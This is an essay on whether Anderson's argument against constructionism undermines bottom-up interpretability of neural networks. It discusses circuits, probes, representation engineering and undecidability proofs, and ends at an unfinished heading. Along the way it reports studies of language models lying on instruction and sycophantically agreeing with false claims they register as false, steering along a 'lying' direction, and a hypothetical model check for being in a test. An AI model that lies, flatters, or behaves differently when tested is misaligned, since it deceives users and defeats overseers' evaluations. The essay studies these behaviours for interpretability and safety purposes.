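# Does the failure to rebuild wholes from their parts count against bottom-up interpretability?

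## Anderson's claim and two ways of looking inside a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It is needed because nobody designs the mechanism inside a network. Developers write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. Bottom-up interpretability identifies a network's components and how they connect, then combines these accounts into an explanation of the network. Top-down interpretability starts from a high-level property such as honesty and looks for the pattern of internal activity that goes with it. Some advocates of the top-down approach argue against the bottom-up one with a claim from physics that knowing the parts of a system, and the rules they obey, does not enable anyone to rebuild the whole.

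### What Anderson accepted and what he rejected

Anderson (1972) made the claim in *More Is Different*, an essay in the journal *Science*. He worked on the physics of solids and liquids, at Bell Labs and Princeton among other places, and shared the 1977 Nobel Prize in Physics. He was arguing against a ranking of the sciences based on the idea that if everything obeys the same few laws, only the people looking for those laws do fundamental work, and everyone else applies the results. Forty years later, in an interview with Matthews (2012), *Questions and answers with Philip W. Anderson*, he still described the essay as an attack on the idea that finding the underlying laws is the most significant task of science.

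Anderson wrote that he "fully" accepted reduction, the explanation of a system by its parts and the rules they obey. He rejected constructionism, his name for the claim that one can work out the whole from the parts and their rules. People tend to treat constructionism as a corollary of reduction, but Anderson denied that it follows. He wrote that constructionism fails when faced with "the twin difficulties of scale and complexity". The behaviour of a very large collection of particles is not a simple extrapolation from the behaviour of a few. New properties appear at each level, and discovering them takes as much inspiration as discovering the laws did. He added that the basic laws do not change at larger scales. Ordinary matter obeys quantum theory and electrodynamics throughout, but it is difficult to work out its behaviour from those laws.

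His best example is superconductivity. Some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. A block of tin does this, but a single tin atom does not. By Anderson's account, physicists had every fundamental law needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone did. In 1957, John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained that electrons in the cold metal attract one another weakly through vibrations in the crystal, form pairs, and then move in a correlated way. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) called this theory the canonical example of what he had meant.

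The theory that ended the delay added no new fundamental law, but it did not start from the laws alone either. McKenzie (2025) points out in *Emergence* that descriptions of the superconducting state as a whole mostly came before the account in terms of electrons. The physicists who produced that account in 1957 already knew what they had to explain. Physicists have been less successful at predicting superconductivity before anyone has observed it. Its appearance in several later classes of material came as a surprise, and the calculated temperatures at which materials start to superconduct often differ from the measured ones by around 50 per cent, even for the metals that physicists understand best.

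### How a language model computes

The networks at issue are mostly large language models, which take in text and predict what comes next. Nearly all use a design called the transformer. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things.

First, its attention heads move information between positions in the text. Given "The capital of France is", a head might move information about "France" to the last position, where the model produces the next word. Then a block of neurons works on each position separately. A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total to produce a single number. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. The numbers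 the network computes along the way, called activations, change with every prompt.

Neither step overwrites what was there before. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, write the rule for one layer as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the attention heads add, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the neurons add. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes the current sum as input and adds its result. After the last layer, one more multiplication converts the sum at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

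The additive form lets researchers isolate what a single head contributed. It also lets them use the logit lens, which applies the final conversion early to show which word the unfinished sum makes most likely. Huan and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, after telling it to lie about the capital of Australia. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared in the middle layers before the model had begun its reply.

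### Parts, and ways of testing them

Engineers build networks from neurons and heads, but these are poor units of explanation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions across many neurons. An example would be "this passage is in French". The usual explanation for why features don't correspond to single neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A layer of 1,000 neurons might hold 5,000 features if only a few are active at once, and one neuron might then respond both to French and to legal citations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, note that it remains unclear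 whether superposition is true or just a useful way to think.

A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out one task, such as a few attention heads that copy a phrase from earlier in the text. Researchers test such a claim by interfering with the network. Ablation removes a component or overwrites its output. For example, researchers might set one head's output to zero and see whether the copying stops. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is" as an example. If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation affects which country the model is answering about. The test cannot detect what the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

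A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations without interfering with the network. For example, a probe can learn from a few hundred labelled statements to tell true from false. But a probe can succeed by finding something that merely accompanies the property, and the network may not use what the probe finds.

### One question from both ends

Suppose someone wants to find out whether a model "knows" that its answer is false. Here "knows" can only mean, roughly, that the model's activations distinguish the false statement from a true one.

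Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, worked from the bottom up to test whether a model that agrees with a user's false statement has failed to notice the error or has noticed it and agreed anyway. Pandey measured how much each attention head's addition to the residual stream changed between prompts in which the user was wrong and prompts in which the user was right, and did the same for plain true and false statements on different subjects. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, 13 of the 15 heads with the largest changes were the same in both measurements. Across twelve models from five companies, the median overlap was 67 per cent. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma raised the rate of agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging statements went from 69 to 70 per cent.

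Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. That accuracy figure also shows that the circuit is incomplete. If the model judges statements equally well without these heads, some other part of the network must be able to judge them, so the circuit explains deference better than it explains knowledge. At 70 billion parameters, patching the heads still had strong effects, but ablating them no longer showed that the model needed them, which Pandey attributes to redundancy.

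The top-down route skips the search for heads. Huan and colleagues built 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for a lie and the other for the truth, and took the average difference in the residual stream at each layer:

$$\Delta h^{(l)} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[h^{(l)}(x^{\text{lie}}) - h^{(l)}(x^{\text{honest}})\right]$$

After some statistical cleaning, this gives a direction $v^{(l)}$ for lying. Each word of a new reply gets a lying score, which measures how far its activations point along that direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, $h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \lambda v^{(l)}$. This pushes the model towards lying when $\lambda$ is positive and towards honesty when it is negative. None of this requires knowing how the network computes the direction or what later layers do with it.

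The drawback is uncertainty about what the direction stands for. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports probes that separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly from layer 4 on. When the same statements had a "not" added, the probes from layers 4 to 10 called nearly all the true ones false and the false ones true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes carried over well between most kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lying, the case Pandey studied. Training on all the kinds together recovered most of the lost performance, so a general direction does seem to exist, but a researcher who tested only plain facts would not have known that the first probe had missed it.

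Researchers freely combine the two approaches. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used both probes and patching, and traced instructed lying in a 70-billion-parameter model to 46 attention heads. Besides finding their direction, Huan and colleagues showed that zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads cut lying to about the rate at which the model gets such questions wrong by accident. Sharkey and colleagues count both approaches as mechanistic interpretability, though the term more often refers only to the bottom-up one. The bottom-up approach starts with a component and looks for its role, while the other starts with a role and looks for the component that fills it.

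### What would count as reconstruction

A neural network differs from a block of tin because anyone who has its weights and code can run it and reproduce its behaviour exactly, including its mistakes. If rebuilding the whole from the parts meant only this, constructionism would be trivially true of networks. But Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers with a complete description of a network, including every weight and operation, still could not say how it tells a cat from a dog. The dispute is about explanation, and in that context "reconstruction" can mean at least three things.

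Reconstruction by derivation means working out a system's behaviour from its parts and rules without having observed that behaviour. This is the closest to what Anderson had in mind. Running the network does not count, because that is observing its behaviour. Until recently, hardly anyone could have attempted such a derivation from raw weights. In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could name the video game a small network had learned to play by looking at the network's 17,253 weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, then gave two AI models a network for the game Breakout and told them to translate it into ordinary code without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

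That is a full derivation, but the network was an unusually easy case. Astra had written the weights itself, following a plan rather than training the network. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were not zero, and the units behaved like on/off switches. A trained network uses nearly all of its weights. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on games of their own, Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but never worked out which action hits the mole.

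Reconstruction by replacement requires less foresight, because researchers can observe the running system for as long as they like beforehand. They then replace parts of it with their explanations of those parts and check whether the behaviour survives. Sharkey and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Nick Cammarata and co-workers replaced the curve-detecting part of an image network with simple handmade substitutes.

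Reconstruction by comprehension means combining explanations of the parts into an account of the whole that is short enough for a person to use. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this is possible for the most capable systems. They note that three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, while nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing Go well. A network that handles language or images has learned a great many particular facts about the world, and they see no reason why those facts should fit on a page. They also reject the analogy to a gas, whose countless molecules a physicist can summarize by temperature and pressure, because gas molecules are interchangeable and the learned parts of a network probably are not. Still, they accept that someone may find an intermediate language in which such networks make sense.

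How much their doubt matters depends on what the account is for. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, and an engineer checking for one kind of deception may not need an account of the whole network. An account can also succeed in one sense and fail in another. A substitute made of ten million documented pieces could keep a model running perfectly but be of no use to a reader, while a one-page account could help an engineer foresee a failure but be far too rough to run in the model's place. Evidence about networks therefore has to be matched to the sense it tests. A failed swap counts against replacement, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a shorter, rougher account would help.

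## The argument from Anderson to top-down analysis, and whether it holds

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used Anderson's claim to argue for top-down interpretability. They wanted to detect and control high-level properties of language models, such as honesty and the tendency to seek power, through representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. Their introduction cites *More Is Different* for the view that complex phenomena "cannot simply be explained from the bottom-up". It then cites the physicist Murray Gell-Mann for the advice to choose units of analysis that yield general rules at the level of the phenomenon. They argue that the right unit for a property like honesty is the representation, not the neuron or the circuit.

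They took their picture of the two approaches from cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, a physiologist who explained reflexes by tracing connections from one nerve cell to the next, and it explains thought in the same way. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains thought by the joint activity of populations of neurons. Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and has to look left or right to report which way some of them are drifting together. A Sherringtonian account follows the signal from neurons that respond to leftward or rightward motion to neurons downstream that add up the evidence, and then to the eye movement that begins once the total passes a threshold. A Hopfieldian account treats the activity of hundreds of neurons at one moment as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and describes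 the decision as the path this point takes. The wiring still matters in a Hopfieldian account because it explains the shape of the space, which in turn explains the decision.

Zou and colleagues classify mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian and their own work as Hopfieldian, and they write that the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex phenomena. In an appendix, they add that emergent phenomena are by definition absent from the parts, so a highly reductive account tends to miss them. They also warn that changing low-level mechanisms often has diffuse and unexpected effects on the rest of a system, which makes those mechanisms a poor means of control. But in the same appendix they concede that one can in principle derive a network's representations from the interactions among its neurons, and object only that this may not be useful. They end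 the appendix by recommending both kinds of research, with "staircases" between the levels.

### The 2025 version

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, took a harder line in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written with Laura Hiscott. The essay recommends putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and assuming, for planning purposes, that it will not work out. It does not mention Anderson, but its reasoning is close to his. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They argue that today's AI models also consist of huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections, so researchers should begin with the models' higher-level characteristics, as they do with other complex systems.

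The essay adds an argument from tacit knowledge, the knowledge people use but cannot put into words. A driver who picks one parking space over the one beside it often can't say why, because too many small influences went into the choice. Advanced models are similarly complex, so it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of their reasoning. Size is also a problem, because the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might fill a paragraph. An explanation that short will leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

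One section of the essay lists interpretability methods that it describes as raising hopes and then disappointing. That record would count equally against the field whether or not Anderson was right about physics, so it needs to be judged separately from the argument in principle.

### The argument in four premises

Neither text sets out the argument step by step. A fair reconstruction is:

1. Knowing a system's parts and the rules they obey does not enable anyone to work out the whole.
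2. A large neural network is the kind of system for which this is true.
3. Bottom-up interpretability can succeed only by working out the whole from the parts.
4. Properties such as honesty follow regularities of their own, which researchers can find and use without knowing the parts.

The conclusion is that researchers should start from representations of such properties and expect little from neurons and circuits.

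The first premise is Anderson's, and the history of superconductivity supports it. Anderson denied that one can start from the laws and reconstruct the whole. Zou and colleagues' paraphrase changes this to a denial that one can simply explain the whole from the bottom up. That is close to denying reduction, which Anderson fully accepted. The 1957 theory of superconductivity does explain the whole from its parts.

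The point about emergence by definition does not close this gap, because a property can be missing from every part and still be fully explained in terms of the parts. No single gear in a clock tells the time, for example, but the gears and their arrangement explain how the clock does.

### Anderson on taking things apart

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument, as Anderson's own essay shows. Near its end, he calls the relationship between a system and its parts "intellectually a one-way street". He expected synthesis, or building up from the parts, to be "all but impossible", but thought analysis, or taking the system apart, might be "fruitful in all kinds of ways". One of his examples was the Josephson effect, in which quantum waves from two superconductors interfere on a scale large enough to measure. He thought Brian Josephson would probably not have discovered it if physicists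 had not already understood what goes on inside a superconductor. His other example was the reduction of genetics to biochemistry. He also rejected another physicist's advice that each science should develop its own field without trying to connect it to others.

Bottom-up interpretability is analysis in this sense. Researchers already have a trained network, can observe its behaviour, and ask which parts produce it. Pandey began with models that agree with false statements, then looked for the attention heads involved. Nobody had to predict that behaviour from the weights alone. If "working out the whole" means reconstructing it by derivation, the third premise is false, because the field doesn't depend on such reconstruction.

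That does not mean Anderson's argument supports the circuit-by-circuit approach. He complained about molecular biologists who seemed determined to reduce everything about the human organism to "only" chemistry, and he thought each level of organization between the two might need a whole new set of concepts. His simplest example is ammonia, a molecule of four atoms. Chemists describe it as a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Strictly, a state of the molecule that does not change with time must be an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse, so it is not pyramid-shaped. Anderson nevertheless challenged his readers to predict the flipping from quantum mechanics without using the pyramid.

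If explaining a four-atom molecule requires a concept that the basic laws do not supply, explaining a language model very likely does too. This supports the top-down insistence on choosing good units, but it doesn't show which units to choose, or whether to look for them top-down or bottom-up.

### Universal laws and learned weights

The second premise is that neural networks are the kind of system Anderson was writing about. They do have many parts that interact in complicated ways. But Anderson had a particular account of why new behaviour appears in large systems, and that account does not obviously apply to neural networks.

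Anderson called this broken symmetry. The laws that govern ammonia do not distinguish the pyramid-shaped molecule from its mirror image, and the molecule shows the same symmetry by flipping between the two forms. Hydrogen phosphide has the same structure but weighs twice as much, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flip at all. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, stays in whichever form it has. The laws are still symmetric, but the larger molecule no longer shows that symmetry. In very large collections of atoms, the change becomes mathematically sharp, as when a liquid freezes into a crystal. Zou and colleagues do not argue that honesty arises in a language model through a similar process. Anderson warned that there might be "no useful parallel" between complexity in simple physical systems and in biological or cultural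 ones, except that in both cases analysis is easier than synthesis.

He also set apart structures such as DNA or a line of type, which are regular enough to read but vary from one position to the next and so carry information. A file of trained weights resembles a line of type more than a crystal. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, make a similar distinction among complex systems. In what they call "knowledge-out" systems, complicated behaviour comes from simple parts that are all nearly alike. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed or trained its atoms to do so. Language models are "knowledge-in" systems. Their complexity comes from their training text, and training adjusts every component individually.

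This difference weakens the second premise. Quantum theory holds for every material, so it does not single out what tin will do, whereas a network's weights are specific to that network and determine everything it does. Researchers also have unusually good access to those weights. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, and reasons that they should be much easier to understand than living things. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, add that experimenters can change a network in any way and observe all the consequences, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

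The same difference makes trouble for the fourth premise, that high-level properties follow usable rules of their own. In a talk called *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Andy Zou illustrated this premise with the ideal gas law:

$$PV = nRT$$

The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of a fixed amount of gas $n$, with $R$ a constant. We can use it without examining the molecules because, as Zou put it, statistical mechanics protects the rule. That protection comes from averaging over an enormous number of molecules that are all alike, and Lillicrap and Kording objected to the gas analogy on the grounds that the parts of a network probably are not.

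Krakauer and colleagues accept that networks can have high-level rules. They read "more is different" as a claim about coarse-graining, in which a system at a larger scale can be described by fewer, new variables and by rules connecting them that still predict what it does. On this reading, emergence makes complex systems easier to understand, and top-down analysis would find nothing in a network without it. Whether such variables exist is an open question for each network. In a knowledge-in system, they argue, behaviour alone cannot settle that question, and researchers also have to describe the local mechanisms from which the high-level property arises.

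Their example is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a compact internal model of the board, which would be a good high-level variable. Another group then argued that this was really a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb. Someone who only watched the network make legal moves could not tell which group was right. The same question applies to directions for honesty, which could reflect a compact variable or many separate rules.

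### Features are already a higher level

The contrast between neurons and populations of neurons also no longer describes what the two camps do. Bottom-up researchers have mostly moved from single neurons to features. A feature that is a direction across many neurons is a pattern of population activity, which the Hopfieldian view treats as primary. In 2023, Zou and colleagues already described circuits as connections between "individual neurons or features".

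*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes the overlap explicit. To philosophers, a representation is something inside a system whose function is to carry information about the outside world and so guide the system's behavior. Explaining a network by its features therefore means explaining it by its representations. The paper also distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. If a direction in a network's activations stands for "this text is in French", the direction is the vehicle and being in French is the content. Both camps look for vehicles and have trouble establishing their content, as with Huan and colleagues' direction for lying.

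The camps still differ in how they search and how far they go. Top-down researchers choose a concept first, so they can miss anything they did not think to ask about. Bottom-up researchers more often break activations into a long list of features without choosing the concepts beforehand, then trace how these features act on one another. They can end up with many features that nobody needed. The two camps therefore disagree about where to put effort, but Anderson's essay barely addresses that question. Like Sharkey and colleagues, Kästner and Crook count the top-down approach as a kind of mechanistic interpretability, because it too tries to find the parts of a network that do a particular job.

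### Working upwards as well as downwards

Biologists have long explained things by their parts without expecting to derive an animal from its molecules. According to Kästner and Crook, biologists do three kinds of work, usually going back and forth between them. Decomposition breaks something a system does into smaller functions. Localisation assigns each function to a part of the system. Recomposition rebuilds the system, or a piece of it, from the explanation.

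Williams and colleagues borrow a phrase from the philosophy of science and say that researchers have to look "down, around and up". Researchers usually start at the top, with a behaviour that needs explaining, and can stop at any of several levels. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a basic step in a larger mechanism, or ask how the neuron fires and find another mechanism made of ion channels. Neither level is more mechanistic than the other. Williams and colleagues therefore think the field can dismiss the charge of reductionism in the AI Frontiers essay.

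A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Depending on how researchers set it up, the list contains fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones. Many in the field think this means they haven't found the true list yet. Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no true list, and that researchers should judge a list by how well it supports prediction and intervention for their purpose.

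This is a good answer to the charge of reductionism, but it commits the bottom-up side to showing how the parts work together, which may be more than it wanted. If explaining by parts includes working back up to the whole, then a team that explains forty attention heads on forty tasks, but never shows how the heads operate together, has done only part of the job. Kästner and Crook make this complaint about other ways of explaining AI, which they say produce separate findings and miss "the forest for the trees". They want mechanistic interpretability because they think safety requires insight into how a system works as a whole. By that standard, the top-down side can fairly ask bottom-up researchers to explain the whole system.

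Kästner and Crook's main example, a handmade substitute for the curve-detecting circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, does include a step back up from parts to whole. The original circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. One of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following the explanation of how the circuit works, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning that a wrong explanation would very probably have failed it. That seems right for curves, but the test covers only curve detection, which is an early step in recognizing a dog.

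Understanding only fragments of a model can still be useful. Researchers found that they could fool CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with text, by sticking a written label on an object. The model identified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. They also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and predicts others like it, without requiring an account of the whole model. The complaint about fragments therefore applies most strongly to anyone who claims to understand a whole model or wants to certify that it contains nothing dangerous.

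### Whether a short explanation is possible

The AI Frontiers argument about size would apply even if the parts did fit together. A terabyte-sized model takes up about a trillion bytes and a paragraph less than a thousand, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. The essay argues that if so short a text captured what the model does, engineers could probably build a vastly smaller model to do the same job. It quotes a similar point from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago. Potts often hears a more general version from sceptics, who say that faithful explanations get longer as systems get more complex, until they are useless to people.

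This is a good argument against reconstruction by comprehension if the account has to be complete and fit on a page. Potts's reply, that networks are closed and deterministic, does not answer it. Those properties make experiments easier, but a closed, deterministic system can still have no short description. Krakauer and colleagues quote bottom-up researchers at Anthropic who traced the computations in one of the company's models and concluded that a faithful description apparently takes "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

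Few people need the whole account, though. An engineer checking one behaviour can use just two pages of a thousand-page manual if it has a good index. Kästner and Crook also note that patterns recur inside networks, so one description can cover many parts. InceptionV1 has many neurons that detect the same shape at different angles, and researchers could describe the algorithm behind the 50,000 parameters of its curve circuit in a few English sentences. Only experiments can show how much language models repeat patterns in this way. Much of what they store is separate facts, which cannot be summarised as briefly as curve detectors.

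The worry about unusual cases is more serious, because an account that captures only the general pattern will fail in just the cases where a safety engineer needs it. But it applies to top-down methods at least as much. A direction for honesty summarizes a model of many billions of weights in a few thousand numbers per layer, which compresses the model far more than a circuit diagram does. The probe for truth that failed on statements containing "not" missed an unusual case in exactly the way the essay describes. The compression argument is a reason not to treat any short account as a guarantee, but it gives no reason to prefer top-down accounts.

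The argument from tacit knowledge adds less. The driver who can't explain a choice of parking space shows that people have limited insight into themselves, but researchers who copy activations from one run to another don't rely on the network's own account of its reasons. The remaining point, that too many small influences go into a decision for anyone to list them, repeats the argument about size.

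### Irreducible computation

Another argument says that even a perfect description of a network would not allow anyone to predict it. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, takes the idea of computational irreducibility from ecology and applies it to advanced AI. Suppose a system moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$$

One can always find the state after a million steps by applying the rule a million times, but some systems have a shortcut. If the rule is to double the current number, the state after $t$ steps is $2^t x_0$, which can be calculated without the steps in between. Astronomers can likewise calculate where the Earth will be long before it gets there. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip the intermediate steps, so the only way to learn what it will do is to run it. A system can be irreducible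 even when its rule is simple and deterministic.

Park expects that an advanced AI acting in a complicated environment will be irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be. If so, the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it in that exact environment, and no amount of data about its insides will provide a shortcut. He cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, a 1.6-billion-dollar effort to simulate a brain, largely by building up from neurons. Nearly a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it, and Park blames its failure on irreducibility.

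The comparison is a poor fit. The project was trying to build a working simulation of a brain without knowing the brain's full wiring. Researchers who study a neural network already have a working system, because they can run the network itself, and are trying to understand it. The project's critics also objected to other things, including a decision to sideline scientists who study thought and behaviour.

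The larger difficulty is that irreducibility rules out only detailed predictions. Ecologists may be unable to predict which tree species will fill a particular gap in a forest, but they can predict roughly what mix of species the forest will have. Without tracking individual animals, biologists can explain why most species that reproduce sexually have about as many male as female offspring. Park accepts that coarse-grained models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, though he expects those predictions to be narrow in scope.

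Erik, a commenter on Park's post, built a reply on this concession. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. Nobody can work out its next move without running it or something equivalent. But someone who knows roughly how it works, including that it searches ahead and gives high values to winning positions, can predict that it will probably win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation in a model that checks whether the model is still in a test environment, and find that altering the result changes the model's behaviour. Erik called this story unrealistically optimistic, but nothing in the argument from irreducibility rules it out. Park replied that he was "not completely pessimistic" about coarse-grained information.

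Interpretability is also mostly meant for making coarse predictions. We can run a model to see how it answers a particular prompt, but it is harder to predict how it will behave on the many prompts nobody has tried. Park is right that knowing a model's internals can't make up for not knowing what situations it will meet. But this limits every method, so it does not favour representation engineering. In his post, Park is as doubtful about reading a model's hidden knowledge from detailed internal data as he is about circuits. The coarse-grained models he has in mind come from fields such as game theory and do not involve looking inside the AI system.

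### Whether local explanations combine

Given these replies, the argument must replace its premise that bottom-up work has to derive the whole from the parts with a more modest one. The new premise is that explanations of separate parts do not combine into an account that could stand in for the network or that a person could use. That would give the top-down side a good case without any help from physics, but if the new premise is false, Anderson's essay does not count against the bottom-up approach.

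Whether explanations of the parts can be combined depends on how much the parts interact. Suppose that removing one component raises a model's error rate by 2 percentage points and removing another raises it by 3. If removing both raises it by about 5, researchers can study the components separately and add up what they find. If removing both raises it by 30, each component can compensate for the loss of the other, and separate studies would miss this. Zou and colleagues suspect that networks are often like the second case. They cite experiments in which models kept working after researchers removed entire layers, and they consider these results incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. The redundancy that Pandey suspected at 70 billion parameters would also be consistent with their view.

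Kästner and Crook reply that decomposability is a matter of degree. One network may decompose more cleanly than another, and the same network may decompose for some tasks but not for others. They add that we can learn how decomposable a particular network is only by seriously trying to decompose it.

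## Formal results on recovering a whole from its parts

Trying to decompose one network shows only how well that network decomposes, but mathematicians can ask whether a full description of the parts is always enough to work out the whole. They have proved that it is not for some idealised physical systems. These proofs are the strongest formal support for Anderson's claim.

### Magnets that compute

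Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, set out to strengthen Anderson's claim with a proof. They used the Ising lattice, a standard simplified model of a magnet. Each point on a grid holds a spin, which is either 0 or 1 and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. The energy of the whole grid is

$$H = \sum c_{x,y}\, s_x s_y + \sum M_x s_x$$

Here $s_x$ is the spin at point $x$, $c_{x,y}$ is the strength of the interaction between neighbours $x$ and $y$, and $M_x$ is an external magnetic field. The ground state is the arrangement of spins with the lowest energy. Gu and colleagues considered infinite grids built by repeating one small block, so a short list of numbers describes every interaction in the grid.

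They asked whether that list is enough to work out large-scale properties of the ground state, such as its magnetization, the proportion of spins in state 1. They proved that no general method exists, by making the magnet do the work of a computer:

1. They choose the interactions in a block so that its lowest-energy arrangement carries out a logical operation. Once the spins along one edge are fixed as inputs, the spins on the opposite edge must take the correct output values.
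2. They join these blocks so that successive layers of the grid hold successive states of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same local rule. Some cellular automata can run any computer program.
3. A magnetic field fixes the first row, which supplies the program and its input. The ground state then contains the program's entire history.
4. They add "magnifier" blocks, which fill with 1s or 0s depending on a single spin in the computation. The magnetization of the whole grid now depends on what the program does.

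Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Many other questions about what programs do are undecidable in the same sense. A general method for calculating magnetization could be used to answer some of those questions, so no such method can exist. The same argument applies to several other standard quantities, including how far correlations between spins extend.

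This result concerns reconstruction by derivation, and it is stronger than Anderson's claim. He thought building up from the parts was nearly impossible in practice, whereas the theorem shows that no method can work every time. But it does not show how often a method fails. Gu and colleagues note that physicists can solve many repeating lattices. They suggest that some unsolved cases, such as the three-dimensional Ising model, may have no solution, but they do not prove it.

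### Why the proof does not carry over to a finite network

The proof needs an infinite lattice, because a program that never stops needs unlimited room. Gu and colleagues raise this as an objection themselves and accept that most scientists would call the behaviour of any finite system computable. They reply that physicists cannot understand real materials without concepts such as the phase transition, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. That defence is reasonable for physics, but it's much less clear that explaining honesty in a language model requires an infinite limit.

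In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) treats a high-level description as a way of sorting a system's detailed states into groups and ignoring the differences within each group. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and ten states in 115,975. The number grows quickly but stays finite for any finite system, so a program could in principle list every possible high-level description. A finite deterministic system must also eventually return to an earlier state, so an exhaustive search could settle which variables will ever matter. Palessandro concludes that strict undecidability disappears for finite systems, although the search may be hopeless in practice.

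A language model with fixed weights and a maximum prompt length is finite in this sense, because one could in principle run it on every possible prompt. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. A complete derivation of the model's behaviour would therefore take too much computation, even though the problem is decidable. The theorem would come closer to applying if a model could write and reread notes without limit, though real storage always runs out.

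Palessandro also has a result about infinite systems that bears on Anderson's ammonia example, where the useful concept did not come from the basic laws. Palessandro constructs two systems with the same detailed states and the same complete list of candidate high-level variables. In one, the variables needed for prediction keep changing, but in a pattern that can be worked out beforehand. The other runs a universal computation, and no procedure can tell, for every variable on the list, whether it will ever be needed. So even someone with the complete list may be unable to find out which variables will be useful. For a finite network, the difficulty is again the amount of computation required.

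Even among finite systems, small examples can be a poor guide to large ones. Physicists often simulate lattices of increasing size and extrapolate. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)* (2015) shows that this can fail for some quantum lattices. The spectral gap is the difference between a system's lowest energy and the next lowest, and in these lattices it can suddenly appear or close at some threshold size. *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2015) gives examples of lattices that look classical below a certain size, although the infinite lattice is in a distinctively quantum phase of matter.

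This warning matters for bottom-up interpretability because its most complete successes have been on small networks. However, the physicists designed their lattices to change abruptly. Experiments would have to show whether trained networks also do so as they grow.

### When an algorithm describes a network

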